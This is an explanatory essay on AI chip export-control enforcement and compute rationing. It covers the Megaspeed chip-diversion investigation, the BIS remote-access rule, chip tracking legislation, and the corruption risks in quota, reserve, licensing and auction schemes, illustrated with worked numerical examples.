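The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, shows how hard it can be to prove that chips were diverted even when investigators know who bought them. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia's products. If all those chips had been sold to China at a 50 percent premium, the gain would have been about $1 billion, but nobody has publicly established that any were.

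The Commerce Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official timeline of the Megaspeed investigation. Commerce opened it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that Singapore had begun its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases.

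Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a conflict of interest in dealings with Megaspeed because of his past personal relationship with Alice Huang. The conflict became public only in November 2026. On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's chips were being smuggled into China, which he had long denied. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he said he learned of the government's investigation in 2024, and that Nvidia later found Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. By that account, Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed for at least five months after he learned of the investigation.

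In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that he had not thought Megaspeed was doing so. Even a sincere belief is a weak safeguard, because a seller that asks few questions is unlikely to become suspicious. US export rules therefore treat a seller that deliberately ignores the facts as if it knew them. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls.

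On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy American goods and are normally refused one. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the listing rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that diversion occurred. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges as of 1 December.

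### Who held up the investigations?

Citing unnamed officials, The New York Times reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce Department's Megaspeed investigators in August 2025 and said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given him permission. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the inquiry then stalled. The Commerce Department said it had acted "strictly by the book". The Justice Department took over the case at its own request, which is normal for a criminal matter because Commerce cannot prosecute.

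By August Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, but it still had an interest in the outcome of an inquiry into its past sales. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia would cooperate with any government inquiry.

On the day of his testimony, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported a wider allegation, that interference by Lutnick and others had frustrated Commerce investigators so much in 2025 that they began taking cases to the FBI. It also reported that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips allegedly sent to China had almost stopped. "Cases died inside Commerce," one former official said, according to Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). The November joint statement had instead credited the progress on Megaspeed to the department's "excellent work" under Lutnick. He is due to testify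 about Nvidia on 17 December.

Former officials may hold grudges, and BIS lost many staff in 2025, which would slow investigations even without interference. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also complained on the record, telling CNBC that Commerce had yet to blacklist Megaspeed and that "commerce has the pen" (Stanciuc 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Four departments had reportedly wanted the company listed for months. Commerce denies a report that Bessent confronted Lutnick about it at the White House. The interdepartmental committee that decides on listings can add a company by majority vote, so the other departments should have been able to list Megaspeed if the proposal had come to a vote.

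Trade policy may explain much of the delay. Before 23 November, BIS had added no company to the Entity List since October 2025. The administration had held off listing more than 100 other companies flagged as security risks because it wanted to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Such a freeze would have delayed Megaspeed's listing regardless of who supplied its chips.

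Investigators with access to the files could test these explanations. If the aim was to placate Beijing, cases involving other companies' goods going to China should have stalled as often as Nvidia's. If officials were protecting Nvidia, its cases should have stalled more often. If BIS was short of staff, cases unrelated to China should have slowed too.

The evidence that officials can block enforcement is fairly strong, although the people accused dispute it. The public evidence that anyone bought this protection is much weaker, because the reports describe access and pressure, and no payment is known. Blocking a case in one department was less effective because investigators could take it to the FBI and the Justice Department. They had no such alternative for the blacklist, because only Commerce could publish it.

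### The rule on remote access

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often legally rent one abroad. The law firm note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that BIS had confirmed in May that the licence requirement applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries when they bought chips. But a subsidiary could still rent chips owned by others.

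The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it receives the chips. BIS reviews applications case by case.

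"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit covers a single data centre or several that operate as one. A Chinese company could therefore rent 700 chips in each of five unconnected data centres, 3,500 in all, without a licence. Training a large model this way would be harder, because training needs chips that exchange data quickly, but the company could still use the chips to answer users' questions.

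The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses what a shopping site shows its customers. The same chips can run other models, so BIS will have to rely largely on what customers tell the data centre about how they use the chips.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face future export restrictions. American allies waited 76 days on average for chip licences in the first half of 2025. If BIS is no faster, a data centre that applies late could miss the deadline, so help speeding up an application will be valuable.

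### Five countries and an American exception

The same rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. The rule also formally abolishes the Biden administration's diffusion rule, which BIS had never enforced.

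Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need this licence if the exporter files certain reports. Suppose an American and a Malaysian company each order 10,000 chips for data centres in Malaysia, and chips rent for 2 dollars an hour. If the Malaysian company waits 76 days for its licence, its American rival can earn about 36 million dollars in rent before the Malaysian data centre opens. The exception therefore gives American cloud companies a reason to lobby for adding more countries to the list.

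BIS can justify treating American companies differently because US courts can reach their records and managers more easily. But Hao Global was an American company, and prosecutors' largest allegations involve servers from an American manufacturer. Foreign buyers may also set up American companies to claim the exception. BIS will have to find out who controls these companies, as the FCC did with the small bidders that DISH was financing.

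The rule also shows how other departments can bypass a reluctant one. Agencies seldom say that someone else wrote a rule they publish, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one.

### Tracking the chips

Congress may require chips to have a way of showing their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Legislators are negotiating whether to include it in the annual defence bill, which they expect to finish in December. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*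 (2026).

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for exported chips. The department could choose among methods such as site inspections, statements by the companies and signals from the chip itself. A signal's timing limits how far away the chip can be, because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore contacts a chip and gets a response within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, would need at least 30 milliseconds to respond. A slow response proves little, because network traffic also causes delays. The chip also needs a secret key so that another machine cannot respond for it.

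The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia already has software called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang told the Senate helps detect smuggling. That makes it harder to believe that tracking is infeasible, although a system that customers choose to install is easier to build than one that must resist smugglers.

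Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which smugglers could prepare for if they knew the date. Unannounced inspectors would be harder to fool and would have less to sell, since advance warning is one of the easiest favours a corrupt inspector can provide. Automatic signals would remove the opportunity to sell warnings, but they show only where a chip is, so BIS would still depend on data centres to report who was renting it.

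## Proposals to ration compute by quota, and a market that already does

Tracking chips would help officials enforce rules on who may have them. Some officials and researchers have also proposed to limit how much computing power a country, a company or the whole world may have. None of these limits is in force, but each would give somebody eligibility, allocation and enforcement decisions that others might pay for:

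| Proposal | Who decides who may apply | Who decides who gets how much | Who catches cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule (January 2025) | BIS, using a list of allies and approved companies | A fixed cap for each country, then the order in which BIS approves applications | BIS, helped by exporters' reports |
| Draft replacement (March 2026) | BIS | Officials negotiating with foreign governments | Exporters at small sites, visiting US officials at large ones |
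| Compute reserve (2024) | The reserve's managers | The same managers | The same managers, by monitoring use |
| Expiring on-chip licences (2025) | A national regulator or treaty body | The same body, at every renewal | The chip, which stops when its licence runs out |
| Global quotas (2025) | An international council | Governments, for chip makers and for buyers | National agencies and international inspectors |

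### Country caps in the diffusion rule

BIS issued the *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) a week before the Biden administration left office and gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply. Companies based in the United States or 18 allies could get chips fairly easily for use in those countries, and BIS would normally refuse exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country had a cap of 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027, which is 50,000 H200s. Digital Policy Alert gives a similar figure. India had the same cap as Iceland, and Poland, a NATO member, was not among the 18 allies.

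A fixed cap leaves officials no discretion over a country's total, but it does not determine which companies get a share. BIS would normally approve applications until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards, which amounts to first come, first served. Suppose three companies in one country each want 25,000 H200s. The two whose licences BIS issues first use up the cap, and the third gets nothing until BIS raises the cap. An official who can move an application up the queue then has something to sell, as officials in India's telecommunications department did in 2008.

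A government could also double its country's cap by giving the United States security assurances, and negotiators would have decided which assurances were good enough. At the earlier example's gap of 20,000 dollars a chip, another 50,000 chips would be worth 1 billion dollars.

Small orders needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Each buyer could get 26.9 million units a year this way, or about 1,700 H200s. BIS treated all companies with the same ultimate parent as one buyer, so a smuggler would have needed front companies with separate owners. Thirty of them could have bought 51,000 H200s in a year, more than the country's three-year cap, and Venezuelans set up briefcase companies for much smaller gains.

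Large data centre companies could apply for an authorisation instead of individual licences. For a universal authorisation, which covered many countries, BIS had to decide on a complete application within 30 days and could not add to the published requirements, which left little room for favours. For a national authorisation, which covered one country, BIS could add conditions based on that country's risks and ask its government for promises first. BIS acknowledges in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that export control law requires its rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely", a standard the universal authorisation came closer to meeting.

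Companies and friendly governments protested the rule. In May 2025, just before exporters had to comply, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS formally repealed most of it in November 2026. Since the caps never took effect, nobody knows how companies would have competed for shares under them.

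### Chips in return for investment

The Trump administration came close to a replacement in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that Commerce Department officials had drafted a rule requiring American permission for almost every export of AI chips. Reuters' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* (2026) described a document that set conditions by size:

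- Even an installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a licence, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that stopped them from being linked into a cluster.
- For up to 100,000 chips, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the United States.
- For up to 200,000 chips, American export control officials might also visit the site.
- For 200,000 chips or more, the foreign country might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

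The Commerce Department confirmed that it was debating new rules and said it wanted to formalise the approach it took in its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both agreed to invest in the United States. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Alper and Nellis of Reuters that the rule could reduce smuggling to China, but that its worldwide reach suggested the administration wanted bargaining power over allies more than security.

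Investment is a poor way to charge for access because nobody can easily tell what it costs the buyer. If permission to buy one chip is worth 20,000 dollars, permission to buy 200,000 is worth 4 billion. A foreign fund that pledges 40 billion dollars for American data centres would give up about 4 billion over ten years if it earned one percentage point a year less there than elsewhere, and nothing if it earned the same. The pledge would look the same in either case when it was announced, so officials would have wide discretion to decide which offers were generous.

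The department withdrew the draft on 13 March, a week after the reports appeared. An administration official called the discussions preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

Officials had also discussed limiting each Chinese company to 75,000 H200s, with AMD's equivalent chips counting towards the total (Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026)). Outsiders could easily check a limit like this against a published list of approvals. BIS evidently did not apply the limit, because by May it had approved twice as many chips for Tencent.

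Under a separate programme, officials would choose the sellers. In October 2025 the Commerce Department asked for public advice on a plan to support groups of companies that export complete packages of American AI technology, including who should belong to these groups and how officials should evaluate their proposals (Federal Register, 2025). If chosen groups get their chips licensed more easily, companies will compete to join them.

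### A government that buys the chips

Sastry and colleagues considered a limit on how much AI computing power the industry may produce each year. They pointed out that the limit would raise prices, hurting buyers who already struggle to pay, and discourage companies from building factories. It would also give the government little say over who got the chips.

A proposed alternative is a "compute reserve." A government or group of governments would buy most or all of the most advanced AI chips at the market price, then resell them or rent out computing time at a pace it considered safe. The reserve's managers might review the evidence every six months. If AI was advancing too quickly, they could fill half of each order and keep the remaining chips until the next review, renting them out for low-risk work in the meantime.

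If the reserve resold its chips at cost to buyers it chose, those buyers would keep the whole quota rent, so would-be buyers would compete for the managers' favour just as they would for a licence. An auction would bring most of that rent to the public.

The managers would also know about each release before anyone else. A trader who learned a week early that the reserve would hold back half the chips could bet on the shares of cloud companies. Sastry and colleagues compare the reserve to a central bank, which governments try to protect from party politics and private interests, but warn that the reserve could give its managers too much power.

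Stored chips also lose value as newer ones appear. If a reserve held chips worth 3 billion dollars and their price fell by 30 percent a year, they would lose about 450 million dollars in value in six months. The shortage of 2026 has pushed up rents for older chips, so a reserve might have made money this year, but its managers could not count on that. No government appears to have set up such a reserve.

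### Chips with a licence that runs out

A regulator could also ration the use of chips after their sale. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe "offline licensing", in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, explain how each licence could cover a fixed amount of computation:

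1. A regulator issues a digital licence for a set number of operations, which the chip can verify.
2. A counter in the chip or its built-in software adds up the operations.
3. When the chip reaches the limit, it stops or slows down drastically.
4. The owner asks for a new licence. The regulator can renew it automatically, or refuse if, for example, the chip has moved to a prohibited country.

The owner can load the licence from a physical device, so the chip needs no internet connection. An H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so a licence for 10²² operations would last about 117 days if the chip ran nonstop at that speed.

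Expiring licences would greatly reduce what a smuggled chip is worth. If a chip rents for 2 dollars an hour and has 30 days of computation left, its buyer can earn only about 1,440 dollars. Nobody would pay a smuggler 50,000 dollars for the chip unless they expected to get a new licence.

However, each renewal would give an official another chance to demand a bribe. A data centre with 10,000 idle chips loses 480,000 dollars a day in rent at the same rate, so its owner would pay a lot to speed up a delayed renewal. Renewing licences automatically, with refusals only on published grounds, would remove most of that opportunity. The secret keys used to sign licences would be even more valuable, because anyone who stole or bought one could keep smuggled chips running indefinitely. Requiring several people in different organisations to sign each licence would make this harder.

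Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version of offline licensing that relies on the chip's built-in software could be ready within a year, but that well-funded owners might tamper with it. Stronger protection would require redesigned chips. O'Gara and colleagues present offline licensing as a future option and say that researchers still have to solve tampering and privacy problems. American legislators are pursuing a more modest requirement that chips be able to show their location.

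### Quotas for the whole world

Al Ramiah and colleagues would combine such licences with limits on production and sales, to stop anyone from training a dangerously powerful AI system. Chip-producing countries would agree on a total and divide it among their own manufacturers. An international council, perhaps under the G7 or the UN, would classify buyers and set a quota for each class, while national export agencies would issue the licences. Inspectors would compare each factory's output with its records, and an expert panel would regularly revise the thresholds.

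The main model for production limits in these proposals is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets annual quotas for controlled drugs based on expected legitimate need. For AI chips, officials would have to rely heavily on buyers' own forecasts. European companies got too many free carbon allowances by predicting high emissions, and AI companies would have the same reason to exaggerate.

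Dividing control among governments would also repeat the weakness of the textile quotas, under which China's officials chose the exporters, often badly. Chip makers might also gain, since limiting production raises prices. Sastry and colleagues noted that producers in many industries favour such limits for this reason, but thought a quota would probably reduce chip makers' profits because their prices were already so high.

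Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that governments are ready for their plan, and none has adopted it.

### Google's internal market

Google already rations AI chips by price among its own teams. Managers used to negotiate how to divide them every three to six months. *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that replaced much of this bargaining. Thousands of employees use it every day, and it allocates several hundred thousand chips for training AI models, or at least a tenth of the company's AI chips.

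1. Google sets each business unit's share of the total purchasing power, for which the unit pays out of its budget.
2. The unit's managers give each team a steady income of credits, an internal currency.
3. Teams put their jobs in order of priority, and software bids for them. A team can set the highest price it will pay for a job.
4. About once a minute, the system finds a price for each type of chip that matches demand to supply.
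5. The system charges teams for the chips their jobs actually use.

In the simplest case, a team that wants d chips and bids b credits gets

min(d, b/p)

chips at price p, and the system chooses the p at which these amounts add up to the supply. Suppose there are 1,000 chips. Team A wants 800 and bids 6,000 credits, team B wants 800 and bids 3,000, and team C wants 100 and bids 2,000. At a price of 10 credits, A gets 600 chips, B gets 300 and C gets its 100. If Google then takes 450 chips away for a more urgent use, the price rises to 20. A falls to 300 and B to 150, while C keeps its 100 because it was willing to pay more per chip. Nobody has to negotiate.

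The engineers compared the market with a similarly large group of the same type of chip that managers allocated in the old way. On average, jobs occupied 93 percent of the chips in the market and 75 percent in the other group. Low-priority work that filled spare chips took up about 6 percent of the market's chips and 34 percent of the others, so prioritized work used about 87 percent of the chips in the market and 42 percent outside it.

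Some of that difference may come from the type of work, since the market suits jobs that can tolerate interruption and Google did not assign teams to the two groups at random. The figures also show how busy the chips were, which is easier to measure than whether they did the most valuable work. The evidence that teams respond to prices is stronger. When Google added a new type of chip, its price was very low at first because few teams had adapted their software to it. Teams switched without being told to, and the price soon rose almost to that of the older type.

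A government would find this much harder. Sivan and colleagues say that everyone at Google shares the goal of creating value for the company, and that managers can settle disagreements by giving orders. Companies applying to a government are rivals, and can sue it, lobby legislators or donate to campaigns. Google also owns the chips, sees every job and can take a chip back within minutes. A government would be selling permission to use machines that belong to somebody else, perhaps in another country.

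A manager at Google can still favour a team by giving it more credits. But the credits buy only computing time, so neither the manager nor the team can sell the favour for cash outside the company.

Even colleagues could manipulate this market. A business unit could issue many credits, let its teams save them, then issue far fewer, so that each saved credit bought more. A team could also submit a huge job designed to fail, which would raise the price for everyone and cost the team nothing. To prevent this, Google relies partly on a policy that forbids staff to disrupt others' work. The engineers' proof that the market is efficient assumes that no single team is large enough to change the price, which is often false when governments sell chips to a few giant companies.

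### An auction with five bidders

Suppose a government sells 100,000 permits, each of which allows a company to buy one chip for 30,000 dollars. It has screened the applicants and cleared five to bid. The sale follows the uniform-price rule, so every winner pays the lowest accepted bid. Each company here bids what a permit is worth to it:

| Company | Permits wanted | Bid per permit | Permits won | Total payment | Gain after paying |
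|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | $25,000 | 40,000 | $600 million | $400 million |
| B | 30,000 | $22,000 | 30,000 | $450 million | $210 million |
| C | 20,000 | $18,000 | 20,000 | $300 million | $60 million |
| D | 15,000 | $15,000 | 10,000 | $150 million | $0 |
| E | 20,000 | $5,000 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

The permits run out partway through D's order, so every buyer pays $15,000 per permit and the government collects $1.5 billion. If it had given the same permits to the same companies for free, they would have kept $2.17 billion instead of $670 million.

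Bidders can still gain by corrupting the screening. If an official disqualifies C, the government has to accept part of E's bid to sell all the permits, and the price falls to 5,000 dollars. A then gains another 400 million dollars, B another 300 million and D 150 million. Together they could pay up to 850 million for that decision, and the sale would still look honest.

**Few bidders.** A can lower the price on its own. If it asks for only 34,000 permits, the government again has to accept part of E's bid. A pays 5,000 dollars a permit and gains 680 million dollars instead of 400 million, while the government's income falls to 500 million. Limiting each company's share would not prevent this. If nobody could buy more than a quarter of the permits, the price would fall to 5,000 dollars even if every company bid honestly. A minimum price of 12,000 dollars would work better, because E's bid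 would no longer count. A would still pay 15,000 dollars a permit and gain nothing by asking for less. But officials have to choose the minimum without knowing what the permits are worth to each company, and bidders will lobby them to lower it. Five companies that meet at every sale could also learn to divide the permits among themselves, as some bidders in American spectrum auctions did.

Company A might hoard permits just to keep chips from its competitors. If it bids for 60,000 permits at 25,000 dollars each, the price rises to 18,000 dollars, Company C gets only 10,000 permits and Company D gets none. This costs A an extra 480 million dollars, which a company might gladly pay to delay a rival in a market worth tens of billions. Permits that expire after three months would make hoarding more expensive, because A would have to outbid its rivals again at the next sale. A rule that companies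 must use their permits would help less, since A could buy the chips and run unimportant work on them.

If one manufacturer makes the only suitable chip, it can raise its price and take money the auction was meant to collect. If it charges 40,000 dollars a chip instead of 30,000, each permit is worth 10,000 dollars less to every bidder. The permit price then falls from 15,000 dollars to 5,000, and 1 billion dollars goes to the manufacturer instead of the government. The government could make the manufacturer commit to a price before the sale, but it would then have to decide what price was fair. The higher chip price costs the public money but doesn't give buyers a new reason to bribe anyone.

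If each permit covers one chip of any kind, companies will use it for the fastest chip available, and total computing power will grow whenever a better chip comes out. Measuring permits in total processing performance avoids this. Selling 25,000 permits every three months instead of 100,000 a year would also let the price follow changes in the technology, although smaller sales may attract fewer bidders.

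**Harm to others.** An auction favours the buyers who can earn most from the chips, even if their use of the chips harms the public. Suppose each chip A uses does 12,000 dollars of harm to other people. If the government charged A that much extra per permit, A would bid 13,000 dollars instead of 25,000 and win only 35,000 permits, after B, C and D had bought all they wanted. This is the best result for society if the estimate of harm is right. But the charge would wipe out A's 400 million dollar gain, so A would have that much to gain from influencing the officials who make the estimate. If the harm could be catastrophic, no charge is adequate and the only safe course is to keep the buyer out.

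### Sell, review or leave alone

Economists who favour selling permits, such as those who made the case for spectrum auctions, want to leave officials as little as possible to give away. A tax would leave them even less than an auction would, because there is no fixed number of permits to allocate. If the government charged a tax of 14,000 dollars a chip, A, B, C and D would together buy 105,000 chips and pay 1.47 billion dollars in tax. There would be no sale to manipulate, though companies would still lobby for exemptions. But if demand doubled, the number of chips bought might double too, so a tax suits a government that wants to discourage purchases better than it suits one that needs a firm limit.

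Supporters of expert review reply that a buyer's bid is no guide to whether it is dangerous, and that a foreign army could outbid a hospital. O'Gara and colleagues argue that governments are more likely than companies to pursue safety without being swayed by commercial incentives. But officials appear to have favoured the president's supporters when granting American tariff exemptions. Sastry and colleagues recommend safeguards such as public consultation on rules, whistleblower protection and an internal inspector general. These make abuse easier to discover, though the Commerce Department already had an inspector general when its officials were holding unrecorded meetings with steel companies.

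Others think the risk of abuse is a reason not to ration compute at all. Sastry and colleagues take this objection seriously. They write that powerful companies may try to use the state for their own ends, that societies have rarely let officials control the pace of a whole field of technology, and that it is an open question whether doing so would be wise. They would restrict compute only where the possible harm is too great for anyone to compensate afterwards, and would exempt small-scale computing.

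The corruption argument against quotas is strongest when they limit buyers who pose no danger themselves. A government that refuses dangerous buyers and lets everyone else buy freely creates no quota rent among the buyers it accepts. Supporters of country caps answer that officials cannot reliably tell which buyers are safe, because a harmless-looking company may resell its chips or rent them out. A cap of 50,000 chips limits how many can leak out of a country even if every inspector there takes bribes. The cap's protection depends on BIS counting the chips correctly, and the diffusion rule's exemption for small orders would have let a determined smuggler get around the cap.
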